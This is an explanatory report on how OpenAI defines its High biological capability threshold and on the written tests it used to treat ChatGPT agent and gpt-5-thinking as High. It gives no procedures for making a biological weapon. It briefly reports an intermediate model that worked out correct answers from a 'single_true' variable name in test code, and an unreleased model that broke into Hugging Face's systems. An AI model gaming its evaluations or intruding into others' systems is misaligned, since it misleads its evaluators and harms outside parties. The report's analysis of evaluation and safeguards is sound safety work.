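# OpenAI's High biological threshold: how novice uplift is defined and the evidence for treating it as met

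## The two designations and the framework behind them

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI released two models under safeguards meant for systems that could help people make biological weapons. It did so under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to measure dangerous capabilities in its models and set the safeguards they require. A model reaches the policy's High level in biology when it could meaningfully help a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological or chemical threat. On 17 July, OpenAI announced that it would treat ChatGPT agent as High, the first of its models to be treated that way in biology. On 7 August, it announced the same for gpt-5-thinking.

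ChatGPT agent answers questions and carries out tasks on a computer. It belongs to the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and combines the abilities of two older products, deep research, which works through many online sources and writes reports, and Operator, which controls a web browser. It can also run code and read files from services such as Google Drive. These details come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025); a system card is the report on safety tests that the company publishes with a model. GPT-5 uses a router to send each question either to a fast model or to gpt-5-thinking, which is slower and more deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

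### Tracked categories and the two thresholds

The framework dates from December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, governed both decisions. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

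OpenAI pays closest attention to its "tracked categories" of capability, which must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must reach the scale just given, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be new, meaning that nobody could have brought it about at the same scale or cost with the tools of around 2021. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Nuclear and radiological capability is on a secondary list of "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

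Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented pathways. In biology, a model would be Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete all the engineering work for a threat without human intervention. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it deploys a High model to the public, and it must protect the model against theft during development. For a Critical model, the safeguards must be in place during development, and version 2 of the framework commits OpenAI to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

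Because it treated ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical help on dual-use biology, which is research with both peaceful and harmful applications. It also ran automated monitors over all of the agent's traffic and set up a process for banning accounts. OpenAI tuned the monitors to catch as much dangerous material as possible, and it concedes that they will sometimes block harmless work.

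Version 2 also removed two lower levels, "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. A model that falls just short of High therefore has no label. But if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, the framework commits OpenAI to starting work on the safeguards before it makes a formal determination.

Biology and chemistry share a single category, but OpenAI tests mainly for biology because it reasons that biological threats have the higher potential severity. It uses the biology results as the indicator for the whole category. A High designation and its safeguards cover both fields, but neither 2025 decision is a finding about chemical weapons.

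### Who decides

An internal body called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) runs the process. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Before a deployment, OpenAI runs its automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. SAG reviews the report, then either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research. SAG does not have to follow the test scores. Under version 2, its determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. If a model has crossed a threshold, SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report and judges whether the protections reduce the risk enough.

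SAG makes recommendations, but "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decisions. Leadership may reject a recommendation or act without SAG's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. The board is the only body in this chain that leadership does not appoint. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and are overseen by the board committee, whereas version 2 of the framework has SAG review every deployment within its scope. The difference may only reflect loose wording in a blog post.

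AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes version 2 of the framework as more sensibly structured than its predecessor but underspecified, because the sections on safeguards barely indicate how much assurance OpenAI must have. That criticism is fair, since the standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI describes the examples it gives as illustrations, not a checklist. Capability determinations are also somewhat underspecified because they rest on judgement as well as scores.

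### How OpenAI tests for dangerous capability

The High threshold depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Suppose 100 biology students try to repair a failed experiment with a model's help, and 100 similar students try with only textbooks and a search engine. If 50 succeed with the model and 40 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model might answer every question correctly and still provide no uplift if the students would have succeeded anyway or could not put its answers into practice.

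Laboratory work is difficult in large part because it requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing the work and seldom write down. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a firm with expertise in dangerous pathogens, wrote a set of multiple-choice questions to test this kind of knowledge. OpenAI says the tacit-knowledge questions are obscure to anyone outside the field, and that finding an answer would require tracking down whoever wrote the relevant papers or knowing people who do the work. The set also includes troubleshooting questions that are meant to be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure themselves.

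The models that OpenAI sells refuse many questions about dangerous biology, so testing them is a poor way to measure their capability. OpenAI therefore makes helpful-only models, which are test versions trained not to refuse. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested both versions of gpt-5-thinking. With its safeguards on, the model refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer and more practical tasks, which is evidence about the safeguards but not about capability. OpenAI reports that the helpful-only version attempted the same tasks and performed at about the level of o3.

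OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: Ideation, Acquisition, Magnification, Formulation and Release. Its main tests include long-form questions on sensitive information and multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, both of which cover all five stages. They are meant to show whether a model can help with the whole process or only part of it.

Most of the testing uses scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that serve as a proxy for whether a model has reached a threshold. One of them has 108 short-answer questions. Each describes a published laboratory procedure with an error in it, along with the failed result, and asks the model how to fix the procedure. OpenAI relies on automated tests because it now releases improved models too often for slow studies to keep up.

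A scalable evaluation has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability in question. TroubleshootingBench, a test introduced with GPT-5, is an example of how OpenAI can set this score. PhD scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and three questions about each. Twelve other PhD experts took the test to provide a baseline, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. The questions are hard enough that most of the experts scored lower, so a model can pass with most of its answers wrong. Passing means only that the model may have reached the capability threshold, because the test compares models with experts and involves no novices.

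OpenAI uses deep dives, which are slower than its automated tests, to check whether those tests measure the right thing. Deep dives can include probing by specialists, assessments by outside organisations, and studies of people doing practical laboratory work. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spend three to five hours trying potentially dangerous tasks with the helpful-only version. The experts then filled in a survey on how well it had done and how much it might help users at various skill levels.

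### Why a test result counts as a lower bound

OpenAI tries to test a model as a capable attacker would use it, at its highest settings, without refusals, and with the best available software built around it. Even so, OpenAI regards the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. A better prompt, further training or a longer run may bring out an ability the testers missed.

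While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent's behaviour seemed to change. Instead of searching and reasoning in long chains, it began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3, the older model, on questions from two of SecureBio's tests. Removing a model's refusals does not guarantee that a test will measure its full ability. On one of those tests, which covers practical knowledge of human pathogens, the ordinary gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7%, while the helpful-only version, which has refusals removed, scored 42.9%. The two versions date from different days in July, so the cause is uncertain, but the helpful-only score alone would have understated the model's ability.

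A low score cannot show that a model lacks a capability, because a better attempt might have scored higher. A high score is stronger evidence, but it can mislead because a model with web access may have found the answer online instead of working it out, a problem that testers call contamination. OpenAI published a score of 43% for a helpful-only o3 with browsing on its test of faulty published procedures, then reported a lower figure in the ChatGPT agent card after further work to remove contamination. A more basic limit is that a test score sets a lower bound on what the model can do on the test, not on what a novice could do with the model, because the novice still has to understand the advice, notice when it is wrong and carry it out by hand.

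### Treated as High, without definitive evidence

In both system cards, OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but had chosen to be precautionary. It added that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of that capability. This precautionary decision fits poorly with Version 2 of the framework, which allows SAG to find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Treating a model as though it had crossed, without finding that it has, is not among the listed outcomes, although OpenAI does not present the list as complete.

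OpenAI has since applied similar reasoning to cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was then preparing for release. Help Net Security noted that OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the threshold had been met. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a rewrite, saying the document no longer fitted the systems it was building.

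OpenAI defined the High threshold by what a person with basic training could do with a model's help. It treated ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as meeting that threshold while acknowledging that it could not show that either model gave such a person that ability. Either the evidence was strong enough to justify acting without proof, or OpenAI based its decisions on something other than evidence about novices.

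## What the threshold says, word by word

OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence about novices. The definition of the High threshold determines what would count as such evidence, and it is a single sentence in version 2 of the framework. A model is High in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI attaches no numbers or worked examples to this sentence, so readers have to infer from the individual words what a study would need to find.

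### The terms of the definition

"Meaningful" sets the size of the effect, but OpenAI gives no figure for it, though it has given figures for other thresholds. In version 2, a model can count as Critical in AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. In the December 2023 beta version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023), a model could reach the Medium level in cybersecurity by, for example, more than doubling the speed at which attackers completed key tasks. For biology, the closest OpenAI comes to a scale is its description of the risk behind the High threshold, a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors. "Significantly" is no more precise than "meaningful", but the phrase indicates that the relevant quantity is the number of real-world attacks.

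By that standard, a very small effect could matter. If 1,000 people with basic training were trying to make a weapon, a rise in their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% would mean one more weapon on average. A trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical conventions. Practical studies can detect only much larger effects, and somebody has to decide beforehand how large an effect would count.

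"Counterfactual" means that only the help a model adds beyond a baseline counts, and OpenAI sets that baseline as "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021. OpenAI does not list these tools, but they presumably include search engines, textbooks and journal articles. They probably exclude the language models that existed in 2021, because OpenAI's criteria for tracked categories describe a similar baseline as one "without access to frontier AI". "Unlimited" makes the comparison demanding, because the person without the model is free to read everything available. Evidence of a counterfactual effect therefore needs a control group of people with similar training who attempt the same task without the model.

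A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". In the beta, OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of such a background, but version 2 gives no example. The phrase could now describe a student who has passed one course or a technician who has spent two years in a laboratory, though the same advice would help the technician much more. It does not describe somebody with no scientific training, a point that press coverage has blurred. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its next models might reach the High level, Fortune (2025) described the danger as coming from people with "little to no scientific expertise".

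The difference affects what an experiment can show. If complete beginners succeeded with a model's help, people with basic training presumably would too, and the model would be High. But people with a year or two of biology might succeed even where complete beginners failed. Success among doctoral students would reveal little about novices. The word "anyone" could also mean either a typical novice or the most capable and persistent one. Trials usually report averages, which describe the typical participant, but an attack needs only one person to succeed.

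"Enables" is the most demanding word in the definition. A model that saves someone a week of reading has assisted them, but it has enabled them only if they finish something they would otherwise have failed to finish. The most direct evidence would be success at a whole task, because a person who completes only four of the five stages of making a weapon does not have a weapon. The word also fits awkwardly with "meaningful assistance", since assistance comes in degrees and enabling sounds all-or-nothing. If a model raises the share of novices who succeed from 5% to 10%, it has enabled one novice in twenty, although the typical novice still fails. OpenAI's concern with the frequency of attacks suggests that the one in twenty should count.

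A "known" threat is one that already exists. The word sets no minimum level of danger, and known threats range from poisons that could kill a few people to viruses that could cause a pandemic. They also vary widely in how hard they are to make, so a model might enable a novice to create some but not others, and OpenAI does not specify how many are enough. Its threat model for ChatGPT agent is narrower. The detailed scenario OpenAI worked through with outside experts involves an attacker who acquires or modifies a known respiratory virus. At some point a modified virus becomes a new threat, and OpenAI has published no rule for deciding when. Because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon, a study has to use a harmless substitute and argue that it is about as difficult to make as the real thing.

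Testing the definition literally would require an experiment. Researchers would recruit people with basic training and give half of them the model without its refusals and the other half the tools available in 2021. Everyone would attempt the whole process with a harmless substitute for the biological threat, and the researchers would compare the difference in success rates with a margin they had set in advance.

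### Why the 2021 baseline matters

The choice of baseline can change whether a model is judged to meet the threshold. In a hypothetical trial, 400 people with basic biology training attempt the same harmless laboratory task in four groups of 100, and each group gets a different kind of help. In the group that uses a new model, 30 people succeed. The table gives invented results for the other three groups.

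| Help available to the comparison group | Successes out of 100 | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 6 | 24 percentage points |
| Today's internet, without a chatbot | 15 | 15 percentage points |
| Last year's model | 27 | 3 percentage points |

With the new model, five times as many people succeed as with the tools of 2021, and twice as many as with today's internet. The improvement over last year's model is small enough that it could easily be chance. Depending on the baseline, assessors looking at the same 30 people could call the new model a serious danger or a routine update. The framework uses the 2021 tools as its baseline, so the relevant gain is 24 percentage points.

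A fixed baseline keeps small increases in danger from adding up unnoticed. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, a gain of three points a year would never look meaningful. After ten years, novices would be 30 points more capable, yet no single model would have crossed the threshold. OpenAI made a similar argument for ChatGPT agent, writing that "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" but that such increases could together take a model across the threshold. OpenAI also uses a dated baseline, researchers' output in 2024, for High capability in AI self-improvement.

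Today's internet is presumably at least as useful to a novice as the internet of 2021, so a control group that uses it in a trial will tend to do better than the framework's comparison group would. The measured uplift will then be too low, at 15 points instead of 24 in the example. A clear gain over today's internet would therefore be strong evidence that a model is High, but finding no gain would leave the question open.

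One reasonable objection to the fixed baseline is that it ignores the alternatives an attacker has now. In the example, withholding the new model would prevent only three successes out of 30 if last year's model remains available. The label may also become less informative as AI improves. Small, cheap models will far exceed the tools of 2021, and a threshold that nearly every model crosses does not help identify the most dangerous ones.

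Rival models can affect which safeguards OpenAI requires for a High model, but not whether the model is High. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High model without comparable safeguards, it allows itself to adjust its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This answers part of the objection, because a model can keep its High label even when its safeguards change. It does not solve the problem that nearly every model would eventually be labeled High.

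### Three versions of the threshold

OpenAI has worded the High threshold in several ways. In the framework, the model must enable a novice to create a known threat. In the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the model must be able to meaningfully help a novice to "create severe biological harm", which OpenAI calls "our defined threshold for High capability" in the ChatGPT agent card. In the threat model section of the same card, the threshold is "uplifting novices to acquire or create and deploy known biological threats".

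These versions describe different achievements. Severe harm, in the framework's sense, involves thousands of casualties or vast economic damage. Suppose that three novices each use a model and each could have done nothing without it:

- Anna makes a small amount of a known agent and never releases it. She has created a known threat, so her case meets the framework's wording. She has deployed nothing and harmed nobody, so it does not meet the other two.
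- Ben obtains an agent that already exists and releases it, injuring a dozen people. His case fits the threat model, which accepts acquiring an agent in place of creating one. A strict reader of the framework could object that he created nothing, and a dozen injuries fall far short of severe harm.
- Clara makes a known agent and releases it, killing thousands. Her case meets all three wordings.

The system-card wording is by far the hardest to meet, judged by what the novice must achieve. Clara has to make enough of the agent and spread it effectively, while Anna does not. The framework and the threat model are harder to rank, because the threat model adds a deployment requirement but does not require creation. The verbs also complicate the comparison, because "help" is weaker than "enable". A model could help a novice towards severe harm without making the difference between failure and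 success.

OpenAI's disclaimer about both models therefore leaves open whether the company had better evidence for the framework's condition, that the models could enable a novice to create a known threat. Someone could consistently believe that a model would get Anna to her goal but doubt that it would get Clara to hers.

OpenAI probably meant "severe biological harm" as shorthand. The framework concerns severe harm, so it would be natural to read "threats" as threats capable of causing it. That reading brings the two wordings closer, but they still differ, because having an agent that could kill thousands is far from killing thousands. The shorthand also omits the comparison with 2021, so a reader cannot tell what the help is supposed to improve on.

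The meaning of "severe" also varies between OpenAI's documents. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 100 people would meet that standard but fall far below the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The system cards cite the Preparedness Framework, so its higher standard applies to the 2025 decisions.

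### The combinations that High and Critical cover

The biological thresholds depend on who receives help and what kind of threat they make. This table shows how version 2 of the framework treats each combination.

| | Known threat | Novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | High | No threshold |
| Expert | No threshold | Critical, if the threat is highly dangerous |

OpenAI's example of a novel threat from an expert is something comparable to a new "CDC Class A" agent (CDC is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention). By comparable, OpenAI means high mortality and ease of transmission, and it warns that such a threat could cause millions of deaths.

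The separate Critical clause covers a model that does all the engineering work for a "regulated or novel" threat without human intervention. Regulated agents already exist, so a model can reach Critical under this clause with a known threat.

Neither threshold covers a model that helps novices create novel threats, but this gap is probably harmless. A model that could guide a novice to make a new weapon could almost certainly guide one to make a known weapon, which would meet the High threshold. If the new weapon were highly dangerous, the model could presumably also help an expert make it, which would meet the Critical threshold.

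Neither the High nor the Critical threshold covers help to experts with known threats. A model could give a trained virologist excellent advice on a known virus that a novice could not carry out without years of laboratory practice. If the model were also no good at designing anything new, it would be neither High nor Critical, however much it helped the virologist.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, its threat model listed help to experts with known threats as "an additional concerning scenario", and OpenAI says it mitigated this risk before launch as well. So the safeguards cover experts even though the threshold does not. But OpenAI adopted those safeguards because it was treating the model as High, a threshold defined by help to novices. The biological definitions would not require them for a model that helped only experts. Whether experts should have their own threshold depends on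 who is likely to attempt an attack, which can't be determined from the wording.

### How the 2023 definition differed

The beta version of the framework did have a level for experts and known threats. It rated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI described its estimates of the upper three levels as speculative. These are the definitions, as they appear in a copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents:

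| Level in the 2023 beta | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Provide information about as useful as existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines |
| Medium | Meaningfully improve the ability of existing experts to create a known threat |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or enable anyone at all to create a known threat, or complete the full cycle without human intervention |

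OpenAI placed expert help with known threats at Medium because it considered the risk limited, since such experts already had "significant domain expertise and reputation". Under the beta's rules, OpenAI could deploy a model that, with safeguards in place, scored Medium or lower. A Medium rating therefore did not stop a release, which fits OpenAI's later reason for removing Low and Medium, that they had played no operational part. Removing them still lost information, because a Medium rating put on record that a model could help experts with known weapons, and version 2 has no equivalent rating.

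Version 2 also made two changes to how help for experts is classified, with less explanation. In the beta, a model that enabled an expert to develop any novel threat was High. OpenAI reasoned that even a weak novel threat could be an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences might not exist. In version 2, help to an expert counts only if the novel threat is highly dangerous, and the model is then classified as Critical. A model that could help an expert develop only weak novel threats has therefore gone from High to no level. OpenAI's list of the main changes in version 2 does not mention this last change.

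OpenAI also removed the clause about "anyone". Under the beta, a model was Critical if it enabled a person with no scientific training to create a known threat, and OpenAI could not develop it further unless safeguards lowered the rating. Under version 2 the same model is only High, because people with basic training could presumably do whatever an untrained person could, and nothing in the definition of Critical applies. OpenAI therefore does not have to stop developing it.

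OpenAI distinguishes between amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and opening new ones, which explains one of these changes better than the other. An untrained person with a known weapon is following an existing pathway, so that case logically belongs under High. An expert with a weak new weapon fits neither description well, and a tidier scheme doesn't seem worth the loss of an early warning.

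The change to the baseline, by contrast, made the threshold stricter. The beta measured Low against "existing resources" and gave no date. As the internet and older models improved, OpenAI could have argued that a new model added little to what already existed. Version 2 fixed the date at 2021, which ruled out that argument and made High easier to reach each year. On balance, version 2 is stricter than the beta about gradual progress in helping novices and more lenient about help to experts.

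### Whether the definition changed in 2026

In Version 2, OpenAI committed to review the framework at least once a year and wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level.

In August 2026, as Constantin reported, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributes the decision to OpenAI's models approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in a document that largely dates from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* uses the milder word "evolve" for the plan. The pressure for change came mainly from cybersecurity. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached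 the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Two weeks later, version 2 still appeared to be in force. When OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, it listed the conditions for that level almost exactly as they appear in the April 2025 text and linked to its April 2025 announcement as the source of the framework. So OpenAI seems to have reached a Critical level without first making the update it had expected.

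On 18 November, OpenAI described further changes to its safety process, including a safety review that a model must pass before moving to the next stage of development. These changes do not redefine what makes a model High in biology. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework between the August announcement and that date, and there is no sign that the biological wording changed, though an unannounced or later edit is possible.

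Similar wording appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published by May 2026 and which sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats the High definition almost word for word, including the comparison with 2021, and Tier 3 does the same for Critical. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that provide "minor uplift" to experts. No tier refers to major uplift for experts with known threats, which is the same gap as in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has promised to publish any material changes to this document, and the reasons for them, within 30 days, so it would have to disclose a change to the biological definition there.

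The newer document also gives examples for each tier, which the Preparedness Framework does not. A Tier 2 model gives "accurate, detailed, and contextually relevant information", much as a subject-matter expert would in conversation. This information makes successful troubleshooting possible, and a non-specialist would struggle to find it on the open internet or in manuals. In the 2025 system card, OpenAI had already described ChatGPT agent's answers to experts in the same words. The examples bring the threshold closer to what OpenAI can measure quickly, since an assessor can judge most of these qualities by reading a model's answers. But the definition above them still requires that the answers enable a novice to create a threat, which an assessor cannot establish by reading them.

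## Written tests of troubleshooting and protocol knowledge

Most of the evidence OpenAI published about ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking comes from written tests that involve no novices. OpenAI relies on these tests because it hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning to work in a laboratory, especially acquiring tacit knowledge and troubleshooting skill (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A model that could diagnose a failed experiment as well as a specialist would remove part of that obstacle.

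OpenAI ran four of its own written tests on ChatGPT agent and added a fifth for gpt-5-thinking. It published most of the exact scores only as charts, but it says whether many of them were above or below the scores of human specialists. Few developers disclose much more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines three unusually detailed reports from spring 2025, including OpenAI's report on o3.

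| Test | Questions | Specialists' scores | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on all five stages | None reported | Above 20% at every stage | Chart only |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350, some with images | 40% when one answer is right, 22.1% when several may be | Above 40% | Above 22.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108, short answer | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below 42%, but the best of the models | Below 42% |
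| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple choice | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80%, behind o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156, short answer | 80th percentile 36.4% | Not in its system card | One point above o3 |

Neither model's results differ much from those of o3, their predecessor. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* also describes the agent's results as similar to those of o3 and other earlier models.

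### Long-form questions

OpenAI wrote the long-form questions and a detailed marking scheme with Gryphon Scientific. A version of o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, marks the answers. OpenAI compared the model's marks with a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the marking in response.

ChatGPT agent and o3, both with web access, scored above 20% on questions about each of the five stages of making a weapon. OpenAI concluded that such models "seem to be able to synthesize biorisk-related information" across the whole process, and later wrote much the same about the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking. A score above 20% is weak support for that conclusion. OpenAI reported no human score on these questions, so readers cannot tell how 20% compares with a specialist's score. A model could also get its points from the easier parts of an answer and miss the details needed to succeed.

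By March 2026, when OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.4, it no longer listed the long-form questions among its biology tests. The multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge was the only test still listed that was designed to cover all five stages.

### Virology troubleshooting

The virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. SecureBio described the test in a 2025 preprint. Virologists who had or were working towards doctorates wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a detailed laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer used the test, VCT covers methods and troubleshooting that could have harmful uses but leaves out explicitly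 hazardous material. The report therefore treats VCT as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk and does not claim that it measures the ability to carry out an attack.

OpenAI has used the questions in two forms. In the single-select form, which it used for ChatGPT agent, the model picks one answer. In the multi-select form, which it used for gpt-5-thinking on SecureBio's advice, the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A blind guess on a single-select question with four options is right a quarter of the time. Guessing rarely works in the multi-select form, because there are 15 ways to tick at least one of four statements and 1,023 ways to tick at least one of ten. This helps explain why the specialists scored 40% in the single-select form and 22.1% in the multi-select form, and why a model's scores in the two forms cannot be compared.

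ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the single-select questions. Every model OpenAI compared beat the average specialist, including GPT-4o, which came out more than a year before OpenAI treated any model as High. Beating the average specialist on this test therefore does not distinguish ChatGPT agent from earlier models. The harder format did little to change this, because every model in the GPT-5 comparison also beat the specialists.

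The multi-select baseline comes from 36 virologists, each of whom answered a set of questions that SecureBio had tailored to them. The baseline score was still only 22.1%, partly because the marking is so strict. OpenAI called this figure the median in the GPT-5 card and the mean a year later. By then it had also adopted a higher bar of 31%, which it now uses as the indicative threshold. This is OpenAI's estimate of the virologists' 80th percentile, rounded up from the 30.8% that the preprint reported for the 78th percentile.

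The question set has changed too. OpenAI counted 350 questions in July 2026 and 322 in September, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 279, including 172 that require images. It reports that the experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images. Small differences between scores from different reports may therefore be due to changes in the questions rather than differences between the models.

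### ProtocolQA and browsing

ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test by FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research. In 2024, OpenAI said that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Luca Righetti, a researcher who works on AI and biosecurity, objected that OpenAI's results did not clearly establish this, because the model had done well on the tests, scoring at least as well as experts on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA.

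Part of Righetti's criticism does not apply to OpenAI's later tests. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of the questions and gave the new version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and both 2025 models scored lower. This version gives OpenAI much better grounds than the multiple-choice one for saying that a model is worse than an expert at a given task.

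The second human score, 54%, is harder to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI called it the "consensus expert baseline". On a multiple-choice test, a consensus score treats the experts' most common answer to each question as the group's answer, which usually raises the score because individual mistakes cancel out. OpenAI has not explained how it formed a consensus from short written answers. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes the same 54% as the 80th percentile of the experts. Both descriptions could be correct, but it seems more likely that OpenAI mislabelled the figure in one of the two years. A mistake would matter because 54% is now the threshold on this test.

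ProtocolQA was also the test most affected by contamination, because a model with web access may find the published procedure and compare it with the faulty one. OpenAI first reported that o3 with browsing scored 43%, one point above the median scientist. After OpenAI removed more of the contamination, all the models in the comparison scored below the median. One point is about one of the 108 questions, so a few answers found online would have been enough to lift o3 above the median.

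For the GPT-5 tests, OpenAI removed a list of blocked websites from the model's search results. An automated classifier then scanned the records of each attempt for signs of cheating, and staff checked every attempt it flagged. These precautions will miss an answer found on an unblocked site if the classifier doesn't flag the attempt.

Whether looking up an answer should count as cheating depends on whether OpenAI wants to measure reasoning or uplift. A looked-up answer doesn't show how well a model reasons about experiments, but it can help a novice as much as one the model worked out itself. A determined novice might have found the same procedure with the search engines of 2021, but one who didn't know what to search for would get real help from a model that found it in a minute. By excluding looked-up answers, OpenAI measures reasoning more accurately but may understate the uplift from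 ChatGPT agent, which was built to do research on the web.

A model can also pick up clues from the test itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company retired a protein-binding test it had used for the Critical level. Each problem had five candidate proteins. Only one was correct, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some intermediate versions of the model worked it out from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true".

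### Tacit knowledge on a multiple-choice test

OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published their 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A PhD expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' consensus scored 80%. Every model OpenAI tested in 2025 scored between these two results.

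OpenAI noticed that browsing raised scores somewhat on this test, although its questions are meant to require experience or personal contacts. The simplest explanation is that clues to some of the answers are online, even if nobody has written the answers down in one place. If a model with no laboratory experience can beat most of the PhD experts, much of the knowledge on the test must be recoverable from text.

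This points to a general difficulty with testing tacit knowledge in writing. Multiple-choice questions can test practical know-how that is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down, such as which supplier's product tends to fail. But they can barely test know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how a healthy culture looks or how hard to press on an instrument. OpenAI has not used one name for the test consistently. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biology research, lists the same question set as "Biorisk knowledge", which is probably more accurate.

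### TroubleshootingBench

TroubleshootingBench is the best designed of the five tests, because it combines unpublished procedures with answers that the model has to write itself. Scientists working in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering supplied the 52 procedures. OpenAI required them to substantially change at least several steps of any procedure they adapted from a publication, which makes looking it up much less useful. The errors are also more realistic than those in ProtocolQA, which OpenAI describes as egregious. Those in TroubleshootingBench are subtle or of a kind that people really make. Other experts then reviewed the questions.

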